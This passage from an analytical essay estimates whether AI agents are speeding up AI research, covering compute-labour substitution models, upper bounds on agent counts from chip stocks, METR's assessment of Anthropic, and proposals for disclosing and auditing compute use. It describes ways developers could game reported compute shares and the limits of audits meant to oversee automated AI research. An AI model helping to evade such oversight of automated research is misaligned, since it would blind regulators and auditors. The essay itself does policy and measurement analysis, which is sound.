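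Whitfill and Wu looked at how companies responded when computing became far cheaper relative to researchers over the decade. If companies used much more compute per researcher as a result, one must be easy to substitute for the other. Whitfill and Wu estimated an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, so on this evidence compute and labour are strong substitutes.

The other version of the model replaces compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run, which is its research compute divided by the compute of its training runs. Training runs grew so fast that each near-frontier experiment became more expensive relative to researchers' wages, even as the price of computing fell. Companies still did not shift spending towards researchers, as they would have if researchers could easily replace experiments. The estimated elasticity is −0.10. The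 model does not allow a negative elasticity, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

The two versions therefore differ on what is scarce. Falling computing prices made experiments abundant if any computation is as useful for research as any other, but experiments became more expensive if they have to be close in size to the newest model.

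The data are not good enough to show which is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company used a third as much for research as for training, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI's estimate for the same year implies that OpenAI used about nine times as much compute on other research as on final training runs. Getting this ratio wrong by a constant factor would not change the estimated elasticity, but a shift in the ratio over the decade would.

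The assumption that research compute is always a third of training compute weakens the near-frontier estimate most. Under that assumption, the number of near-frontier experiments never changes, so the data cannot show how companies respond when experiments become scarce. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge in a footnote that this estimate "could be badly wrong" for that reason. Training compute also appears on both sides of their equation, which probably explains much of its very close fit to the data. The estimate of zero is therefore weak evidence that experiments and labour are strict complements.

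The estimate of 2.58 is not very firm either. When Whitfill and Wu used only data from 2020 onwards, it fell to 1.49, with a standard error of 0.67. When they calculated the price of compute differently, it fell to 0.89, which would make compute and labor complements rather than substitutes. Their headcounts also include operations and product staff. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, now call the findings inconclusive.

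### Work that agents cannot do, or cannot do at once

Even with unlimited chips for experiments, a large number of agents would run into the tasks they cannot do. The model in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* treats research as a set of tasks that complement one another, with an elasticity of 0.61 between them. Once agents have made the automated tasks cheap, people concentrate on the rest, and those tasks set the pace. The ceiling on research capacity, compared with people working alone, is:

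> (share of tasks that only people can do)<sup>−1 ÷ (1 − 0.61)</sup>

Unlimited agents could at most double research capacity if they can do a quarter of the tasks, multiply it by about 6 if they can do half, and by about 370 if they can do 90%. A modest increase in the share of tasks agents can do may therefore raise capacity more than a huge increase in their number. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) likewise finds that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if tasks are automated fast enough.

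Karthik Tadepalli's model does not cover how chips are divided between agents and experiments, which he leaves to future work. In his simulations, AI progress becomes self-sustaining 49% of the time, but the simulations assume that experiments never run short of chips.

Agents also duplicate one another's work. Models of research usually allow for this by raising total research effort to a power below 1. If that power were 0.7, doubling all research effort would speed up progress only 1.6-fold. If labour also had an exponent of one third, 100 times the labour would speed up progress 2.9-fold, compared with 4.6-fold without duplication.

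Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that such models still overstate how much adding researchers speeds up progress. With a power of 0.7, enough researchers could make progress arbitrarily fast. Trammell's counterexample is doubling a robot factory's productivity. No number of today's engineers with today's tools could do this in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over.

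He identifies two obstacles in AI research. Some computations in an experiment have to wait for earlier ones, so more chips allow more experiments at once but do not shorten any of them. Some experiments also have to wait for the results of earlier ones. Suppose an improvement takes four week-long training runs in a row, and researchers need three days after each of the first three to analyse the results and plan the next run. The project takes 37 days. Agents that did the analysis and planning instantly would cut it to 28 days, a speedup of about a third, and a million more agents would not shorten it further.

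Coordination is the other obstacle, because agents have to divide a problem into different useful pieces, learn from each other's results and combine what they find. Trammell expects agents to be better at this than people in some ways, because new copies can start with the same knowledge and share code and experiment logs immediately. So he thinks automation could greatly raise the number of researchers who can work usefully at once. But the number would still be finite, and raising it again would take more research.

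Progress after that depends on how fast the methods for dividing and combining work improve. If they keep up with the growth in research effort, the limit never matters. If they improve more slowly than research effort grows but faster than the technology itself, progress accelerates more slowly than the usual models predict. If they improve more slowly than the technology, automation may raise the growth rate without making it climb indefinitely. Trammell doesn't claim to know which is most likely, and notes that hardly anyone has studied the question.

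### The case that compute limits progress less

Tom Davidson makes the most detailed argument against a tight compute limit in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). A software intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI improves its own algorithms faster and faster on a fixed stock of chips. Epoch AI had argued that such a loop would stop early because extra labour is of limited use without more compute, citing an elasticity of substitution of 0.7 between labour and capital in American manufacturing. If labour and compute have equal weights, that elasticity implies that no amount of labour could make AI progress more than 5 or 6 times as fast as now.

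Davidson finds that ceiling implausibly low because it would apply even to trillions of superintelligent researchers, who could presumably design much better experiments, stop failing ones early, optimise every part of the software and invent new methods. He thinks a ceiling below 10 is implausible and one below about 30 is doubtful, which suggests an elasticity between 0.83 and 1. He also doubts that manufacturing estimates transfer to AI research. They come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varied by about a factor of two, whereas a software intelligence explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. They also measure the effect of hiring more workers of the same kind, while AI researchers might also become smarter and faster. Eight AI researchers surveyed about how much faster AI would progress if every researcher were as good as the best one at their company gave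 a median guess of 6 times.

Some economists find higher elasticities over longer periods, perhaps because firms eventually invent ways of working that suit the inputs they have. Davidson suggests that fast-thinking agents could reorganise research in days or weeks, rather than the years or decades an industry takes.

His most important argument is that research needs experiments, and compute is only a means of running them. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. By improving algorithms, agents could therefore increase the number of experiments as well as the amount of labour. They could also run smaller experiments and extrapolate to larger ones. Eth and Davidson, in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), point out that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4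 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. Some kinds of progress, such as better prompts and software around a model, need few large experiments.

The near-frontier version of Whitfill and Wu's model multiplies the number of full-size experiments by a factor for how well researchers can extrapolate from small ones. The factor is 1,000 if experiments a thousandth of the size are just as informative. Whitfill and Wu assume that the factor stays fixed, but agents might raise it. If agents raised it tenfold, and labour also grew at least tenfold, research could go ten times faster even if labour could not replace experiments at all.

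Davidson concludes that compute probably won't stop a software intelligence explosion in its early stages, but could stop it after a few orders of magnitude of progress. He notes that the curve at an elasticity of 0.83 looks similar to the curve at 1 for a while. The similarity is fairly rough. With 100 times the labour, output is 6 times today's at 0.83 and 10 times at 1. With 1,000 times the labour, it is 10 times today's at 0.83 and 32 times at 1. He gives a 10–40% chance that algorithms improve 100,000-fold within a year on fixed hardware, despite compute limits.

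### Replies

The argument from efficiency works only if small experiments are good enough. If researchers need experiments close to the size of the newest model, better algorithms do not help, because developers use the savings to train more capable models, and the experiments grow with them. Davidson replies that algorithms kept improving over the past ten years even though the world could run fewer and fewer near-frontier experiments, as training runs grew faster than the supply of chips. This is good evidence that near-frontier experiments are not strictly necessary. But developers' compute for smaller experiments grew rapidly over those years, which could not continue with a fixed stock of compute.

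Eth and Davidson concede part of this. As hardware grew, researchers may have found easy improvements at each new scale, and these would run out if the scale stopped changing. To allow for this, they lower their estimate of how many times software improves twofold each time cumulative research effort doubles, from about 1–4 to 0.5–2. Progress accelerates only if this number is above 1.

There is also some evidence that small experiments mislead. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates by Gundlach and others that algorithms for the main phase of training improved 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. A researcher who could run only small experiments would have missed much of that progress. The gap may exist because developers expected to have more compute every year and so looked for methods that work at large scale. If they knew their compute was fixed, they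 might find more improvements at the scale they could run.

Today's agents are weaker evidence for Davidson's other claims, which concern what superhuman researchers would do. Agents make compute scarcer when they set up experiments as badly as GPT-6 Astra set up its pilot in Epoch AI's tests.

Inference Magazine argued in January 2025 that developers are short of compute for experiments rather than of researchers. A billion-dollar cluster costs so much more than the people who use it that a sensible company would hire until compute became the limit. Running a copy of an AI researcher would take chips from the best human researchers' experiments, so the magazine concluded that if the AI's ideas were no better than theirs, the best number of copies to run would be zero. In its example, a model whose ideas are 90% as good would get no use, while one whose ideas are sometimes 105% as good would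 start to get some.

In the production function, many mediocre researchers add up to a good one, whereas in Inference Magazine's account, ideas compete for a fixed number of experiments and only the best get chips, so a mediocre idea adds nothing. That seems closer to how a developer chooses its large experiments. But choosing among ideas is only part of research, and an agent that debugs a training run or spots a flawed design before it uses any chips is valuable even if it never has an original idea. Inference Magazine expected such help to add little, because researchers spend only a small fraction of their time writing experiments. Developers have since run growing numbers of agents, although their human researchers still supply most of the ideas.

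The zero rule's prediction was therefore wrong, but agents use a low share of chips, which is consistent with the reasoning behind the rule. If agents mainly save researchers time, a developer needs only as many agents as its researchers can keep busy, which depends more on staff than on chips. OpenAI's record number of experiments per researcher in August is also consistent with this, though its growing compute may explain much of the rise.

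Inference Magazine names two developments that would change its conclusion. If agents could predict the results of experiments much better than people do, a developer would need fewer experiments for each discovery. If agents took much less compute to run, more chips would be free for experiments. The compute needed to run a model of a given ability has fallen quickly, but developers have kept moving their research to larger models, and the share of compute that agents take has grown.

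Better evidence would have to come from the developers themselves. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams random amounts of labour and compute, perhaps using agents as the labour to save money. Trammell proposes giving increasingly large groups of agents the same problem for the same length of time, such as making the small language model NanoGPT cheaper to train. This would show the point at which extra agents mostly repeat each other's work. The cheapest idea, also from Cunningham and colleagues, is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice both. If they answered 26%, 59% and 100%, labour's exponent would be one third and compute's two thirds. An answer well below 100% for doubling both would mean that extra teams get in each other's way even when they have all the chips they need.

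## What the upper bound shows about acceleration

An upper bound in the millions is only weak evidence that AI has begun to speed up AI research. A developer whose researchers never used agents would have almost the same bound, because it would still buy chips to train its models and serve its customers. Research progress also grows much less than proportionally with the number of agents, so even a developer that ran millions of them might not be progressing much faster.

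### How far a large bound should move a belief

Bayes' rule gives the change in belief that a piece of evidence justifies. It compares how probable the evidence would be if a hypothesis were true with how probable it would be if the hypothesis were false:

> odds after = odds before × (probability of the evidence if true ÷ probability if false)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an outsider gives a 30% chance that AI is substantially speeding up a developer's research, then learns that the developer's compute stock has jumped. The outsider thinks a jump has a probability of 0.9 if AI is speeding up the research and 0.8 if it isn't. The odds before the news are 30 to 70, or 0.43. Multiplying by 0.9 ÷ 0.8 gives 0.48, which is a probability of about 33%, roughly three percentage points higher than before.

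The result depends mostly on the 0.8 chance of a jump without acceleration. Even if a jump were certain under acceleration, the outsider's belief in acceleration would reach only 35%. To get to 50%, the outsider would have to think that a jump had less than a 39% chance without acceleration. That is hard to defend, because Epoch AI attributes the fast growth of OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute to their revenue and funding. It also estimates that OpenAI used only 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, which left plenty of chips for it to rent as its sales grew.

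Several jumps in a row are also weak evidence. Five independent pieces of evidence of this strength would raise the belief from 30% to about 44%, but successive jumps are not independent when the same growth in customers explains them all.

The outsider would learn more from a missing jump. On the same invented numbers, a missing jump has a probability of 0.1 with acceleration and 0.2 without it, so seeing none lowers the outsider's belief in acceleration from 30% to 18%. Even this evidence may stop being useful, because Epoch AI expects the top developers to take a much larger share of the world's chips within a few years, and their growth would then depend on how fast manufacturers can make more. A developer's compute could level off because of a chip shortage while its agents were speeding up its research.

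Converting the chip stock into a number of agents adds no evidence about whether the developer is automating its research, because an outsider would assume the same share of chips for agents and the same number of agents per chip either way. An estimate of 28 million agents is therefore no better evidence on this question than the 8 million H100e it was calculated from.

### What a small bound can rule out

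An upper bound is more useful for rejecting claims than for confirming them. Suppose a company with 2,000 H100e announces that 50,000 frontier agents are doing its AI research around the clock. Even at a generous 5 agents per H100e, all its chips together could run only 10,000. However trustworthy the company seemed, the announcement is false unless it means something other than it appears to.

The company's number might still be right. On a model like DeepSeek V4 Pro, 2,000 H100e could run about 46,000 agents at 30 tokens a second, or about 69,000 at 20 tokens a second, so the number would be possible if the company used the word "frontier" loosely. It might have counted every open session, including those waiting for an experiment to finish. Or it might be buying tokens from OpenAI or Anthropic, in which case the agents run on chips that aren't counted in its stock. An outsider can't use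 an upper bound to refute the number without knowing which model the agents use, how fast they generate tokens, what the company means by "running" and whose chips they run on.

For the largest developers, the upper bound can refute few claims about how many agents they run. OpenAI's bound would rule out a claim of 100 million frontier agents, but the disputed claims concern tens of thousands of agents or perhaps a few million. The bound also rules out less every year. The same assumptions give about 360,000 agents for OpenAI's 103,000 H100e at the end of 2023, so the bound would have refuted a claim of a million agents then but doesn't now.

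### Growth that customers do not explain

Changes in a developer's compute over time might be more informative than the total. If its compute grows by more than its customers and known training runs need, the excess could be going to automated research. Anthropic is a good test case because we can use its securities filing to put an upper limit on how much compute its customers are using.

The table uses 2.5 million H100e for the third quarter of 2026, the middle of the estimated range, and assumes that 60% of it served customers. For the end of 2025 it uses 40%, the average for that year. Final training runs take 10% of the research compute at both dates.

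| Use of compute (million H100e) | End of 2025 | Third quarter of 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole stock | 1.19 | 2.50 | +1.31 |
| Serving customers | 0.48 | 1.50 | +1.02 |
| Final training runs | 0.07 | 0.10 | +0.03 |
| **Unexplained remainder** | **0.64** | **0.90** | **+0.26** |

Customers account for more than three quarters of the rise. The remainder grew by an estimated 260,000 H100e, but that figure is uncertain. The estimate of the 2025 stock could be off by about 37% either way, and the 2026 estimate by 20%. The research share in 2026 could plausibly be anywhere from 31% to 48%, and the 2025 share, which rests on press reports, might be off by a tenth. If these errors are independent, the estimate of the remainder's growth could be off by about 360,000 H100e either way, so the true change could be anything from a fall of 100,000 to a rise of 620,000.

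The remainder would therefore have to grow by more than 360,000 H100e, over half its size at the end of 2025, for the change to be distinguishable from error. Anthropic's agents probably use much less than that. Park (2026), in *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개*, a Korean summary of Anthropic's September disclosures, reports that about 30,000 agents were active at once in August on the company's most-used internal platform alone. This is more than twice the 13,000 estimated from Anthropic's count of agent decisions, and it lowers the ratio between the company's upper bound and its actual use from about 800 to about 330. The compute used by 30,000 agents would equal a twelfth of the smallest detectable change at one H100e each, and half of it at 6 H100e each, the high estimate based on OpenAI's internal spending.

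The test can detect a somewhat smaller change if the same method produces both stock estimates, because errors common to both mostly cancel. The smallest detectable change then falls to around 200,000 H100e, which the 260,000 in the table would just exceed. But Anthropic's 2025 figure comes from a rival's estimate of its power and its 2026 figure mostly from its spending, so little of the error cancels. The test would be even harder to apply to Google DeepMind and Meta. Epoch AI calls its estimates for both "substantially uncertain" and acknowledges some guesswork in its error ranges.

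Even a remainder that clearly stood out would be ambiguous, because it includes experiments, synthetic data and practice sessions for reinforcement learning as well as research agents. OpenAI's research compute roughly tripled in 2025, before its researchers used agents heavily, so this category can grow fast without heavy use of agents. A developer could also run more agents without any unexplained growth by moving chips to them from experiments.

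### What METR found inside Anthropic

The best evidence so far that AI is speeding up a developer's research comes from METR, which had access to Anthropic's records. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

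According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR put the equivalent of two and a half full-time people on the work from 12 August to 29 October. It interviewed about fifteen staff and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR accepted free tokens from Anthropic but no payment. Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reports that METR is a non-profit funded by donations.

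The main published measurement is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many benchmarks. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggests that this last figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because other developers tune their models more to benchmarks. Some of the benchmarks are nearly saturated, and METR is unsure how well the scores reflect ability on messier work.

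Internal models make a large difference to the result. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at released models could see one jump, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise no change in pace. That may be why outsiders expected so little acceleration. *My picture of the present in AI* had earlier estimated that AI makes engineers about 1.6 times as fast but AI progress only about 1.15 times as fast. Anthropic had conceded in June, in *When AI builds itself*, that public benchmarks measure what models can do, and that only evidence from inside a company can show how much the models speed up its research.

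METR guesses that AI is responsible for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%, but calls this judgement substantially uncertain. It thinks other factors contributed to the early part of the speedup in late 2025. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, though researchers reported early signs of such contributions.

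Readers cannot check how METR arrived at the 80%. Anthropic could redact anything not already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the information could help other developers move faster. According to Bot Mutiny, the material METR saw but could not describe included intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, notes that the missing parts include the reasons for crediting AI. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version.

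The public version of Anthropic's August risk report put the speedup below two, but the private version was less certain. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and called it more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure might plausibly exceed two. METR used numbers from that version to calculate that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

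METR is confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute, so even a perfect count of the training chips would have given an outsider no reason to suspect it. A finding like METR's is much less likely to appear when nothing is speeding up. With invented probabilities of 0.6 for such a finding under acceleration and 0.1 without it, Bayes' rule would raise the 30% belief in acceleration to 72%, while the jump in compute would raise it only to 33%.

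Chip counts might still help with the narrower question of how much of the acceleration is due to AI. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written article, summarises a post arguing that METR ruled out training compute as the cause but not compute for experiments. In the post's model, progress is labour to the power 0.55 times research compute to the power 0.45. If agents make researchers several times as productive, a developer should buy proportionally more compute to test their ideas, and compute then accounts for 45% of the gain. Splitting METR's 80% this way gives 44% for AI and 36% for compute.

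The argument assumes that extra chips cost the same as earlier ones. On the post's numbers, AI would get credit for the full 80% if the cost of an additional chip rose about 2.5-fold with every doubling of compute. That is plausible for 2026. Anthropic's stock of compute roughly doubled in the first nine months of the year, while Google agreed to pay SpaceX about three times the price of a long contract a year earlier. It is also unclear what to count as AI's contribution, because if Anthropic bought the extra chips only because agents made them worth buying, AI is still the underlying cause of the speedup.

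Cotra uses the doubling to estimate the labour behind it. A model's abilities depend on training compute as well as on better algorithms, so if algorithms alone caused the doubling, they must be improving perhaps 2 to 3 times as fast. If labour and experiments matter equally, this speedup requires 4 to 9 times the labour, which is the square of the speedup. She raises the figure to about 10 because ideas get harder to find as research speeds up. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about 12 times. If labour's exponent is one third instead of one half, the labour required is the cube of the speedup, or 8 to 27 times, before any allowance for harder ideas.

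Thirty thousand agents at 0.8 researcher-equivalents each would supply about 24,000 researchers' worth of labour, roughly what a staff of 2,700 would need for a tenfold gain. This match means little because Anthropic's research headcount is not public, some of those agents do other work, and Cotra's tenfold gain is a speedup of each person, not an increase in team size. The upper bound can't be used to check the tenfold gain either, because on the most generous assumptions Anthropic's chips could run about 10 million agents, hundreds of times more than that gain would require.

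### Disclosures that would tighten the bound

A few numbers disclosed by a developer would improve the bound more than any further work on counting chips. The table starts from the bound of 28 million agents for OpenAI in December 2026 and applies possible disclosures in order of usefulness, using guessed values.

| Disclosure | What it would replace | OpenAI's bound afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Share of compute that internal agents use | An assumed 70% | 2 million, if the share is 5% |
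| Agent-hours | An assumed 5 agents per H100e | 400,000, if the average is 1 |
| Chip mix | The assumption that every chip is a GB300 or better | About the same for current use |
| Share of compute for experiments | The assumption that all experiments can stop | About the same for current use |

The share of compute comes first because it removes a factor of 14 on its own. Agent-hours give the number of agents directly, and dividing them by the compute the agents used gives the average number of agents per chip, which outsiders can now estimate only to within a factor of about 12. The chip mix and the share for experiments come next, and mainly help estimate how many more agents the developer could add at short notice. Knowing the chip mix would help most for Anthropic and Google, because public benchmarks of agents per chip have covered few of the chips they use.

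Developers have published some of this information. In its September report on research acceleration, OpenAI argues that the public needs to understand how AI drives research inside the companies. Its November update covers agent use, agent use relative to labour costs, how researchers spend their time, code, experiments and its own capabilities index. But OpenAI reports agent-hours per researcher without the number of researchers. It also reports that the share of research compute going to coding agents grew 100-fold, but not the share itself, which could have reached 1% or 30%.

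Anthropic came closer to publishing the agents' share itself. It reported two figures for its research compute in the week of 13 to 20 July, 6% and 12%, but summaries differ on what they mean. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) takes the 12% as the share that went to AI-led research. If so, and if research had about 40% of Anthropic's chips, AI-led research used about 5% of them, including any experiments the agents launched. Park instead takes both figures as safety research's share, 6% of all AI research and 12% of the AI-led part. Park's reading fits better with a measurement Anthropic designed to track how much compute safety work gets, and it would mean the agents' share is still unpublished.

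Several policy proposals would require much the same data. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that each company log every workload in chip-hours, along with its type, the kind of chip and the model, and then publish the shares. The log would separate internal from external inference and record chip types, so it would supply three of the four disclosures in the table, and agent-hours could be added. In the paper's example, a company that slows down cuts the share of its compute used for capabilities research from 66% to 20%. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D*, from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, proposes thresholds for risky kinds of automated research. A company that crossed one would have incentives to move resources to serving customers, building applications or making the research safer. To apply such a rule,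 regulators would need to know how the company divides its compute.

### Secrecy and gaming

Companies object that publishing these numbers would help their rivals. A sudden rise in the share of compute for agents might reveal that a developer had found a way to make them more useful, and a competitor could copy the allocation without knowing the method. This objection is much stronger for the algorithmic details that Anthropic redacted than for a quarterly percentage. Anthropic has already published its safety share for one week, and OpenAI has published monthly changes in its researchers' agent use.

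The more serious difficulty is that developers could game the figures. A developer that wanted a small agent share could label research sessions as reinforcement learning, safety work or product testing, and the boundaries between these categories are unclear enough that an honest developer might do the same. Park's summary suggests that outsiders would need the category definitions and a chance to rerun the classification on a random sample of workloads. A developer could also easily inflate or shrink its agent-hours by changing whether it counts time spent waiting for tools.

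Dean and Larsen concede that their basic scheme could not reliably verify a slowdown if a company tried to cheat. They think stronger auditing could reduce the error to about 6%. If that means six percentage points of a company's compute, an audit would easily detect a cut from 66% to 20%, but it could not distinguish research agents using 1% of the chips from agents using 5%.

Auditors with inside access could avoid some of the secrecy problem by checking the numbers without publishing them. Anthropic plans to host evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. METR's experience suggests that much would still depend on the company. Midway through METR's assessment, before it had reached a conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety work. METR also acknowledges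 that it could lose access in future if it criticises redactions. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, recommends collecting indicators of automated research systematically instead of relying on companies' voluntary releases. It also warns that even good indicators may not settle in advance whether an extreme acceleration is coming.
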